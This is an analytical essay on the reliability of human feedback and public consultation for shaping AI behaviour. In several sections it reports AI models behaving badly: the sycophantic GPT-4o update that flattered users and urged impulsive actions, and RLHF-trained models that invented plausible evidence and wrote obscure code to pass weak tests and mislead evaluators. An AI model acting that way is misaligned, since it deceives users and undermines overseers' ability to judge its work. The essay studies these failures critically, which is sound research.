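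A confident tone can make mistakes harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told several language models to answer either authoritatively, as if they knew the topic well, or cautiously, as if it were unfamiliar. Annotators didn't see these instructions. One group scored the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 5, a second marked specific kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive the answer was. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error.

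Annotators missed factual errors that the researchers found, and missed more of them when the answer was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Overall quality scores were also strongly correlated with assertiveness (0.68). This could happen without annotators being fooled, because a model may sound more assertive when it has something useful to say. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is better evidence that annotators were fooled, though it would be more convincing if the checks had been done by experts unaware of the hypothesis.

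Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes included a reply to a different prompt, and annotators scored it below the reply beside it more than 97% of the time. These annotators would have passed an attention check, yet they also marked the misplaced replies as containing more factual errors. A reply to the wrong question can still be accurate, so a bad first impression seems to have affected their other judgments.

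### Agreeing with the user

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) looked for the origins of this behaviour in a public dataset of answer comparisons that Anthropic had used to train helpful models. The researchers labelled the answers with features such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being preferred. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances, so it conflicts with agreement only when the user is wrong.

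Agreeing with someone who is right isn't flattery, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded answers according to whether the user's claim was valid. It covered three datasets, including Anthropic's and one from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on chatbot answers. Winning answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. The paper concludes that the pressure to agree is local and varies with the topic, the user's openness and how the labels were collected.

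That makes it hard to attribute sycophancy to human feedback as a whole. But a small bias in the data can still grow during training, because training pushes a model towards whatever scores highly. Stiennon and colleagues observed this general problem when they optimised summaries against an early reward model. The summaries improved at first but got worse with further optimisation, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

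### Mistakes that become harder to spot

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model more accurate or just more convincing. In one task, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. In the other task, a model wrote a computer program. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct decisions.

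Evaluators judged the models' output from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they accepted output that was wrong:

| Task | What the reward was based on | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Votes on Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

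The models barely became more accurate in any of the three cases, but evaluators approved of their output 6 to 14 percentage points more often. With the first reward, evaluators chose the wrong one of two answers 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

The models had learned to argue well for wrong answers. Before RLHF, they sometimes invented irrelevant evidence or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Afterwards, their arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence, including statistics, was more plausible. Their programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them.

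Evaluators kept trying after RLHF. They still used the full three minutes on the questions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs than before (558 seconds against 540). When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models became more accurate and their wrong output misled people far less often, so reinforcement learning itself isn't the cause.

The time limit must have mattered on the first task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take 15 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. In three minutes, an evaluator could read about a fifth of a passage. An evaluator who couldn't check a quotation had little to judge by except whether the argument around it sounded right.

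Still, the study doesn't show how much of the effect was due to haste, because no group of evaluators had more time. It also doesn't show that hurried labels teach models to mislead. The deadline applied to the people who tested the finished models, while those whose judgments supplied the first reward had no time limit. For programs, the researchers used no human judgments and designed the reward to resemble what evaluators do, having noticed that they usually wrote two or three simple tests. The results do show that a model trained on an imperfect stand-in for correctness can learn to exploit weaknesses that human readers share. The models had only 7 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in current chatbots could be quite different.

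### Thumbs-up clicks and the GPT-4o update

Unlike an annotator comparing answers, a user who clicks thumbs-up wrote the prompt and knows what it meant. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators could misread what a customer wanted. But users get no instructions about what to reward, they often see only one answer, and most of them probably never click.

Who clicks can greatly change the result. Suppose 1,000 people read an answer, and 600 are pleased and 400 displeased. If 3% of the pleased and 1% of the displeased react, there will be 18 thumbs up and 4 thumbs down, an approval rate of 82%. If annoyance is the stronger motive and the percentages are reversed, there will be 6 thumbs up and 12 thumbs down, an approval rate of 33%.

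In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users. According to OpenAI, the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see there was a problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

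The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI said this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But its early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The clicks probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users can favour agreeable answers.

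A new signal can have this effect even if it carries less weight than the old one. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs data score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the thumbs data get a share w of the total weight, the candid answer leads by (1 − w) − 2w, or 1 − 3w, so the flattering answer wins when w exceeds one third.

Ordinary users influenced the launch decision as well as the training. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated tests looked good, although none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' positive signals over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

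This is a company's account of its own mistake, written within days, rather than an experiment. The update changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresher data, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the clicks contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI more simply blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. In its fuller account, it also promised to block future launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

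Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in clicks from users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They used software to search over 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or in which people handed moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. In some, users asked what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send the reply word for word.

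The researchers then looked at the much rarer conversations in which harm seemed to have happened already. Users who had taken on false beliefs still clicked thumbs-up more often than average, but those who had acted against their own values, or adopted value judgments that weren't their own, clicked it much less often. One typical comment about a message the chatbot had drafted was "it wasn't me". These users seem to have replaced a momentary preference with a considered judgment, but part of the difference arises because the software often recognised these cases by expressions of regret. The ratings also covered whole conversations, and there is no way to know how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

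Clicks like these don't necessarily determine how a chatbot behaves. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the chatbot to take over someone's judgment and generated 32 replies to each. Choosing the replies that the reward model scored highest barely changed how often replies took over the user's judgment. The prompts were artificial and the automated grading was noisy, but the result suggests that a reward model with several aims can avoid amplifying the bias in users' clicks, even if it doesn't correct it.

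### Public votes on chatbot answers

Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own prompts, as ordinary users do, and then choose between answers from two models, as annotators do. Wen and colleagues note that companies use the results to evaluate, train and advertise their models, and that such feedback often comes from anonymous, untrained people who spend as little as a minute on it. People who test chatbots for free are also unlikely to be typical of those who use them at work or for health advice.

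The votes are a fair measure of which answers these visitors like, but a worse guide to accuracy. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes led to the same kind of persuasive wrong answers as one trained on judgments of the task itself.

A site's operators can correct for style by adding it to the formula that turns votes into scores. With length, for example, the gap becomes:

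gap = rA − rB + c × (length of A − length of B)

The data determine c, the advantage that each extra word gives. Suppose model A wins 62% of votes against model B, a gap of 0.49, but its answers are 200 words longer, and across all votes 200 extra words add 0.30. The corrected gap is 0.19, which corresponds to winning 55% of votes between answers of equal length. This correction treats the extra words as worthless, so if model A's answers are longer because they include a necessary warning, the model loses credit it earned.

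Style corrections don't account for selective entry. Suppose a company privately enters ten versions of a model, all equally good, and each receives 1,000 votes. With that many votes, chance typically moves a win rate by about 1.6 percentage points, and the luckiest of the ten versions will score, on average, about 2.4 points above its true win rate. If the company publishes only that score, it will seem to have made progress. New votes on the chosen version would expose the error, but the company would also have had ten chances to learn what voters like.

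### Ratings after people have used an answer

If users sometimes regret what they approved, developers could ask them again later. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that does this. It asked people to rate a chatbot conversation straight away on several five-point scales. When it later detected a related email, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel, it asked them to rate the conversation again.

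Eight people used the extension for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, an average of 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them, for an average drop of 0.38 points. Trust was the only one of five measures to change significantly (p = 0.045), and the result would not pass a threshold adjusted for five tests. Relevance ratings changed more often, but in both directions. Most changes in accuracy ratings were downward.

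The evidence is weaker than one would expect from 71 pairs of ratings. All 29 changes in clarity were downward, yet the p-value was 0.068. The statistical test gives that value for four changes in the same direction, so the researchers probably averaged each person's ratings first, and all 29 changes probably came from four people. The study also had no comparison group that rated conversations twice without any related event. Some of the decline could be ordinary variation in people's ratings, since a rating that starts near the top of the scale has more room to fall than to rise. An email on the same topic also doesn't prove that the person had followed the chatbot's advice.

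The interviews are more informative. One participant relied on a chatbot's description of a workplace policy and confidently repeated it to colleagues, one of whom replied that the policy had been repealed. Another cooked from a chatbot's recipe, found parts of it confusing and got less food than expected. A third used a chatbot's travel plan to narrow down the options but looked up hotel prices elsewhere. Reconsidering could also improve a rating, as it did for a participant who discussed a school project with a chatbot, then read several research papers and raised the scores for accuracy and relevance.

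In each of these cases, people learned something after reading the chatbot's answer. Waiting alone might not have changed much, since most of the Claude users who took on false beliefs still held them and expressed no regret. A later survey would probably have recorded them as satisfied. Delayed ratings are most useful when people find out that an answer was wrong, as they do with recipes and repealed policies, but someone advised to end a friendship may never learn whether the advice was good.

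### Taste, fact and value

For matters of taste, such as warmth or layout, a quick click is good evidence of what the annotator likes, but other people may not like the same things. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and predicted the choices of the fifth. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for annotators whose choices the models had learned from. The small difference suggests that tastes carry over from one annotator to another, but one company had screened them all for the same job. Tastes can also fade with repetition, and a comparison of two answers can't show that a compliment will become annoying by the twentieth conversation.

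Annotators judge facts better when the evidence is on the screen. InstructGPT's lower rate of invented information came from tasks in which they could compare the answer with a source text. They did worse when they had to rely on their own knowledge or look things up. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, agreement between annotators was 0.94 for whether a model had refused to answer, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but 0.64 for whether it had made a factual error. Factual errors also lowered an answer's overall score much less than refusals did. A developer who asks only which answer is better will therefore give too little weight even to the errors that people can find.

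A click is weakest as evidence about the person who made it when the question is one of value. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked annotators whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the answer. They asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the answer contained violence or insulted a protected group. They also had to decide how to handle dangerous requests. They told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, explaining that this was what they really cared about.

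The same annotator could thus rank the same two answers in opposite orders and be right both times, because the ranking would reflect a priority that the company had set. Stiennon and colleagues, whose annotators had followed the researchers' idea of a good summary, thought this arrangement would be inappropriate where people disagree about how a model should behave. They argued that developers should instead bring in members of affected groups, both to define good behaviour and to do the labelling.

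## Asking the public at scale

A public consultation can lead to a rule that applies to everyone who uses a chatbot, including people who voted against the rule, whereas a mistaken rating of one chatbot answer adds one bad label to a dataset. The consultation's organisers therefore have to count preferences accurately and justify the result to those who disagree.

### Whether the Moral Machine should guide policy

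Awad and colleagues built the Moral Machine website to gauge what the public expects of self-driving cars. They argued that people won't buy these cars, or tolerate them on the road, if they find the cars' ethical rules unacceptable. They called the three strongest preferences (people over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old) "building blocks" for discussion, even if policymakers ultimately reject them. They also warned policymakers against treating the data as decisive, because the site's visitors were self-selected. They hoped that governments would organise inclusive consultations.

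Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving had already proposed official guidelines in 2017. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life, as visitors to the Moral Machine did. Rule 9 prohibits distinctions based on personal features such as age, which conflicts with visitors' preference for sparing the young. Awad and colleagues said that a government that refuses to favour children will have to explain why, and should expect a backlash when a car sacrifices a child, but they didn't conclude that Germany should change Rule 9.

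Critics objected to using the results for policy at all. In 2019, Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin published a letter in *Nature* titled *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. *The Immoral Machine* (2019) accused Awad and colleagues of "breathtakingly reckless assumptions" about the cars and about the nature of morality and law.

A 2018 essay in The Conversation was more favorable to the research but gave it only a limited role. It argued that quiz clicks show what people think before they have exercised their judgment, while cars should follow people's best judgments. Clicks also leave out people's reasons, which citizens in a democracy owe each other when they disagree.

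The essay approves of the designers' decision to leave out race and nationality. That decision weakens any simple appeal to majority opinion. Even if most visitors had preferred to save people of their own nationality, few would think cars should do so. Someone therefore has to decide which preferences may count before adding up the responses, and Rule 9 excludes preferences about age in the same way.

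The essay also points out that real cars face uncertain outcomes. Suppose staying on course has a 50% chance of killing a pensioner, and swerving has a 10% chance of killing a child. Someone who thinks the child's death would be twice as bad should want the car to swerve (0.1 × 2 is less than 0.5), but someone who thinks it would be ten times as bad should want it to stay on course. In the Moral Machine, where both deaths are certain, these two people would click the same option.

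Rule 9 may conflict with public opinion less than the clicks suggest. When Bigman and Gray gave people the option of treating groups equally, nearly everyone chose to treat men and women equally. The conflict over age looks real, since most people in Paulo and colleagues' study still preferred to save the child. A larger survey could measure that majority more precisely, but it couldn't settle whether the majority is entitled to put more of the risk on old people.

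### What participants do

Organisers who want public input on AI have tried several methods, which demand very different amounts of effort.

| Method | What participants do | Effort in one exercise | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting on statements | Agree, disagree or pass, and add statements of their own | At least 30 votes | Statements with support across opinion groups |
| Ranking answers | Rank four chatbot answers and explain why | 5 to 20 prompts | Proposed changes to a company's rules |
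| Values interview | Tell a chatbot what matters to them in a choice | About 15 minutes | A map of which values people consider wiser |
| AI mediation | Write an opinion, then rank and criticise group statements | About 15 minutes per question | A statement that the group endorses |
| Deliberative poll | Read briefings, talk in small groups and question experts | A weekend | Opinions before and after discussion |

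### Voting on statements

Polis is an online platform where people vote on short statements that other participants have written. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues used it to write a constitution, or set of principles, for training a language model. They recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and geography. They screened out people who had never come across generative AI, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. The website said that the results would become rules for training a chatbot, which gave participants some reason to believe their votes mattered.

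The researchers wrote 21 statements to start the voting. Participants cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, and contributed 1,127 statements of their own. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive remarks, along with requests that a constitution can't fulfil, such as keeping the chatbot up to date with the news. That left 275 statements.

To choose among them, the researchers used software that groups people who vote alike. It found two groups. Each statement then received a score called group-aware consensus:

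score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

The groups had 708 and 386 members. If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one support a statement, about 79% of all participants support it, but its score is 0.475. The cut-off for inclusion in the constitution was 0.723, so this statement would be left out. A statement that 86% of each group supports would be included, with a score of 0.74.

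*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. The score protects minorities only if the software identifies them as a group. Suppose 5% of each group strongly objects to a statement that 90% of everyone else supports. Agreement in each group falls to 85.5%, the score is 0.73, and the statement still passes.

A score based on agreement also favours statements that hardly anyone could object to. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, give the example of a principle telling the model to choose the response with "the most good qualities", which is little help in answering someone considering an abortion. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. A participant can agree that a chatbot should protect free speech and that it should never say anything racist, without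 revealing which matters more when the two conflict.

### Ranking a chatbot's answers

Asking about particular answers avoids some of this vagueness. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 English-reading people in 19 countries. OpenAI wanted to compare their views with its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants saw prompts for which the best answer is debatable, ranked four answers to each, and explained their choices. They didn't have to read the Model Spec.

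A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

If the 80% counts pairs of answers, random rankings would have scored 50%. A better benchmark would be how often participants agreed with each other, since pairs of trained annotators in earlier projects agreed only 73% to 77% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the reasoning model had previously learned from human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec. Some of its agreement with the public may therefore come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

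Someone also has to turn rankings of particular answers into a general rule. OpenAI tried this in two ways: a researcher read participants' reasons and proposed changes, and a reasoning model searched for patterns of disagreement. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that people wanted the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with the participants.

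Participants also judged each case in isolation. OpenAI gives the example of erotic content, which someone might accept in one conversation without considering how a general rule allowing it would affect children. Jaques made the same criticism of judging one car crash at a time.

### Asking for the values behind an answer

Klingefjord and colleagues tried to find the values behind people's opinions. They recruited 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three prompts, such as a question from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and discussed it with a chatbot based on GPT-4. The chatbot asked what they would pay attention to when deciding how to respond. If someone offered a slogan, it could ask about a time they had lived by the value behind it, or about a person they admired.

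The chatbot then summarised each participant's answers on a "values card". One participant wanted to help the girl find wiser, more experienced people in her life. Another wanted to encourage her to make her own choice without imposing an agenda. These values are more specific than "tradition" or "freedom", and people on opposite sides of the abortion debate could accept both. The researchers report that 97% of participants arrived at a card.

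Participants next read three short stories, also written by GPT-4, about someone who moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm designed for web pages, which gives an arrow more weight if it comes from a highly ranked value. If people judge B wiser than A, and C wiser than B, then C also gets some credit for the first judgment.

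When the researchers showed participants where their own value had ended up, 89% thought its position was fair. That is better evidence of acceptance than a vote count, but the stories may have raised the figure. GPT-4 wrote each story to present the change as a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues accept that a convincing story could sway people. Showing a random half of participants a story with the change reversed would measure this effect.

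Participants approved of values cards from their own prompt about as often as cards from other prompts (38.2% and 38.3% of the time). The researchers take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations, but it could also mean that many cards are too general to fit one situation better than another. The researchers make the same criticism of Polis statements.

### How far discussion moves opinions

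None of these methods lets people respond to each other's arguments at length. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built an AI mediator for this purpose, called the Habermas Machine. In small groups, usually of five, each member privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. Members then ranked the leading drafts, criticised the winner in private and ranked revised versions.

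The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In one, participants preferred the AI's statements 56% of the time over those written by a fellow participant whom the researchers had trained as a mediator and offered a generous bonus. The comparison included no professional mediators.

Discussion through the AI also left groups less divided. The gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue grew by about 8 percentage points on average. In a group of five with no neutral members, one person switching to the majority widens the gap by 40 points, so the average change equals one such switch for every five questions a group discussed, or one in every 25 opinions.

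In another experiment, people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and the gap didn't change, so seeing other views isn't enough to explain the result. But these people didn't talk to each other either, so the experiment can't show that AI mediation works better than ordinary conversation. Views also converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the procedure matters more than the AI.

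Tessler and colleagues then ran an online assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who met for an hour a week over three weeks. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit didn't change.

In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a sample of the public, provide briefings and discussion, and then repeat the survey. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a poll that Meta held with Stanford University in October 2023. Over a weekend, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed 38 proposals about chatbots, while a control group of 1,108 people only answered the surveys. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 percentage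 points in each country.

Support for the claim that people will feel less lonely with AI chatbots also rose in all four countries, with the largest rise, 10.6 points, in Spain. But support for the claim that people will feel less lonely with AI fell in a similar forum a year later, which had about 900 participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. Discussion evidently doesn't always shift opinion in the same direction. The countries, the technology and the briefings had all changed, so any of them could explain the difference.

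Discussion can also reveal conditions people attach to their views that a yes-or-no question would miss. In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India deliberated about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were wary of using agents for medical or financial tasks, but more open to it if the agent had to get approval before finalising an action. Someone with this view could answer either yes or no if asked only whether they support medical agents.

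It is unclear whether such changes of opinion last. Tessler and colleagues measured opinions immediately before and after the sessions, and the 2023 forum's second survey followed soon after the event. The Stanford lab hopes that its polls can provide "durable steers", but testing this would require another survey months later, with a control group, because people can change their answers without any discussion, as participants in the kidney studies did.

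The Stanford lab planned a larger forum on AI agents for 2026, with more companies involved. In September 2026, Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make public deliberation part of international AI governance, was designing community assemblies. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) summarises 50 cases from 22 countries in which organisers used AI in public participation, most commonly to make sense of comments, assist participants and translate.

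### The biases of deliberation

Deliberation can introduce its own errors. Organisers choose the facts and the experts, group members influence each other, and many people can't spare a weekend.

The 2023 forum shows how much the last problem matters. The polling company interviewed 16,344 people, and about a third were interested in taking part. Only 39% of those it invited took part. At those rates, about 13% of the people interviewed would have taken part if the company had invited everyone who was interested. The organisers weighted the results to match each population on characteristics such as age, gender and education, but weighting can't show what the other 87% would have thought after a weekend of discussion. The control group is also an imperfect comparison. It came from the same pool of interested people, but 74% of its members finished, because they only had to complete a second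 survey.

The briefings are another possible source of bias. Meta makes chatbots, and participants in its forum came away more positive about AI in all four countries. But an advisory committee had vetted the materials and supplied many of the experts, and participants may have learned about real benefits. The change in average opinion isn't enough to tell whether the cause was bias in the briefings or learning about real benefits.

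Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, propose checking whether deliberation moves everyone's views in parallel or reshuffles who agrees with whom. Suppose five people rate a proposal 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. If a one-sided briefing raises every rating by a point, the order stays the same. If instead the person at 8 hears a good objection and drops to 4, while the person at 2 hears a good argument and rises to 6, the order changes but the average stays at 5. Parallel movement doesn't prove that a briefing was slanted, however, since a true fact that was new to everyone could have the same effect.

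Group pressure could explain some of the convergence that Tessler and colleagues found. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. But members wrote in private, which removes some of the pressure. Members who saw more statements leaning towards the majority were no more likely to move towards it. The AI's revised statements also gave minority views a weight of 36%, slightly more than the minority's average share of members (29%).

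Software moderated the discussions in the 2023 forum, managing the queue to speak, encouraging quiet members and intervening when people were uncivil. This spares groups the quirks of individual moderators, but those quirks would partly cancel out across many groups, whereas a flaw in the software or in an AI mediator affects every group in the same way. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* raises the separate concern that AI should support the human relationships in a discussion. Tessler and colleagues concede that people who never meet can't build such relationships.

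Organisers also influence click surveys, because they choose the questions and the options. But a member of a discussion group can object out loud to a badly posed question.

### What large samples of clicks do better

The political scientist James Fishkin describes a three-way trade-off between including many people, counting them equally and giving them a chance to deliberate. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* applies this trade-off to digital tools and notes that people with more time and resources can be over-represented in deliberative events. A click survey gives up deliberation to reach far more people.

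Asking many people matters most for finding uncommon views. If 1% of people hold a view, a discussion group of five has about a 5% chance of including anyone who holds it. A national forum of 400 would include about four such people, and the 492,921 people who filled in the Moral Machine's questionnaire about themselves would include about 4,900, enough to compare by age or religion. But the Moral Machine's data could not identify someone who wanted the car to draw lots, however large the sample.

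Large samples also allow comparisons between countries. Awad and colleagues used the same task to compare 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each, and found patterns that random clicking would not produce. Visitors from countries with greater economic inequality more strongly preferred high-status characters, and those from countries with a weaker rule of law were more tolerant of people who crossed illegally. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the more its visitors' choices tended to differ from Americans' (a correlation of 0.49).

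Differences between countries may be more trustworthy than the preferences themselves. If a forced choice exaggerates the preference for the young by the same amount in Japan and Brazil, the difference between the two countries is still correct. The comparison becomes unreliable if the bias varies between countries. For instance, where few people have internet access, visitors to the site may be much less typical of the population.

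### From public input to a model's behaviour

Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence that public input can change a model. They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on a constitution that Anthropic had written for Claude, keeping everything else the same. The two documents shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities.

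The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. The two models did equally well in language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

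The public's model declined to give an opinion on political survey questions more often than the other model did, so its answers resembled those of Americans slightly less, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group. People with strong political views may still want a chatbot to keep out of politics. A developer who trained a chatbot to copy the public's opinions could therefore be ignoring what the public wants from it.

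Huang and colleagues didn't directly test whether the model followed each principle. *C3AI* (2025) notes that no one had investigated this for models trained this way. The experiment also can't show that public involvement reduced the bias, since a constitution with the same emphasis might have worked as well if Anthropic's staff had written it.

After its exercise, OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes to its Model Spec, deferred others, and rejected some on principle or because they weren't feasible. It also said it was less likely to accept changes to its highest-level rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as a framework for training and evaluation, so the changes could affect its models. To measure their effect, OpenAI would have to compare otherwise identical models trained with the old and new wording.

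The other exercises provide less evidence. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet finished training a model on a moral graph when they published their paper. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists what participants wanted but names no product that changed as a result.

Public deliberation has changed at least one important algorithm outside this field. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes how patients, doctors and other members of the public helped redesign the American system for allocating donated kidneys, after complaints that the old one was unfair. Both doctors and patient groups praised the new formula, which weighs ten variables, but the process took 20 years.

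## Collecting better judgments within a budget

Few developers can spend 20 years on one question, as the reformers of the kidney system did. Most have a fixed number of paid hours, which they can use to collect many quick answers or fewer slow ones.

Suppose a developer wants to know how harmful people consider a chatbot's reply, on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. A quick rating takes half a minute. Quick raters tend to miss the same warning sign in the text, which makes their average 5 points too low. A slow rating takes five minutes, and the slow average is only 1 point too low. Individual ratings of both kinds have a standard deviation of 30. The typical (root-mean-square) error of the average is then:

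typical error = √(systematic error² + 30² / number of ratings)

| Time available | Quick ratings | Typical error | Slow ratings | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 40 | 6.9 | 4 | 15.0 |
| 1,000 minutes | 2,000 | 5.0 | 200 | 2.3 |

With 20 minutes, quick ratings win because four slow ratings leave too much to chance. With 1,000 minutes, slow ratings win. The 2,000 quick ratings have almost no random error left, but their average is still 5 points too low. The two methods are equally accurate at:

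30² × (5 − 0.5) / (5² − 1²) = 4,050 / 24 ≈ 169 minutes

The top of the fraction reflects the extra time each slow rating takes, and the bottom reflects how much systematic error it removes. If careful reading also made people agree more, reducing the standard deviation of slow ratings to 15, slow ratings would become the better choice after only 28 minutes.

Slow ratings can have a larger bias of their own, for example from a slanted briefing. If that bias is 4 points, the denominator falls to 9 and the crossover rises to 450 minutes. If it is 5 points or more, slow ratings are never more accurate than quick ones, whatever the budget. A developer also can't observe either bias directly. If the quick average is 5 points too low and the slow one is 4 points too high, a developer who trusts the slow average will think the quick one is off by 9 points instead of 5.

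When a developer has 10,000 replies rated, the reward model learns from all of them together. If raters make the same mistake throughout, the relevant budget is the total of 5,000 minutes, not the short time spent on each reply. That total is far beyond the crossover, where slow ratings are better than quick ones. But slow ratings would cover only 1,000 replies in that time, and a reward model needs variety, which is a good reason to combine the two methods.

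### Using response time to measure strength of preference

A budget also goes further if each click provides more information. A click shows which answer someone prefers but not by how much. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no training method using only the order of people's preferences can always find the model they would like best. If one model gives better medical answers and another tells better jokes, the developer needs to know how much people care about each.

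In the drift-diffusion model, people decide faster when their preference is stronger, so response time could supply the missing information. Recording it costs almost nothing. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a simple estimator. Count a click on A as +1 and a click on B as −1. Then:

v / b = average choice / average decision time

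Here v is the strength of the preference and b is the threshold, the amount of evidence the person wants before clicking. For the patient annotator in the earlier example, v and b were both 1. Their average choice was 0.76 and their average time was 0.76 seconds, so the ratio of choice to time was 1. With a threshold of 0.5, their average choice would fall to 0.46 and their average time to 0.23 seconds, giving a ratio of 2. Hurrying would halve the score gap estimated from clicks alone, but a developer who knows the threshold can multiply the ratio by it to recover the true preference strength of 1.

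Response time helps most with strong preferences. With a threshold of 1, someone with a preference of 2 picks A 98% of the time, and someone with a preference of 4 almost always does. Ten choices from each person would rarely be enough to tell them apart, but the second person decides in about half the time. Li and colleagues fitted the model to three datasets of real choices and response times, then ran simulations based on each participant. Adding response times made it easier to identify each participant's favourite option.

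Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extended the idea to more complex reward models. Their method first estimates how long people take on each comparison, then trains the reward model with a formula designed so that small errors in that estimate barely affect the scores. It beat training on choices alone in a test with real prompts and images. However, the researchers simulated the choices and response times using the drift-diffusion model, so the test doesn't show that real annotators behave this way.

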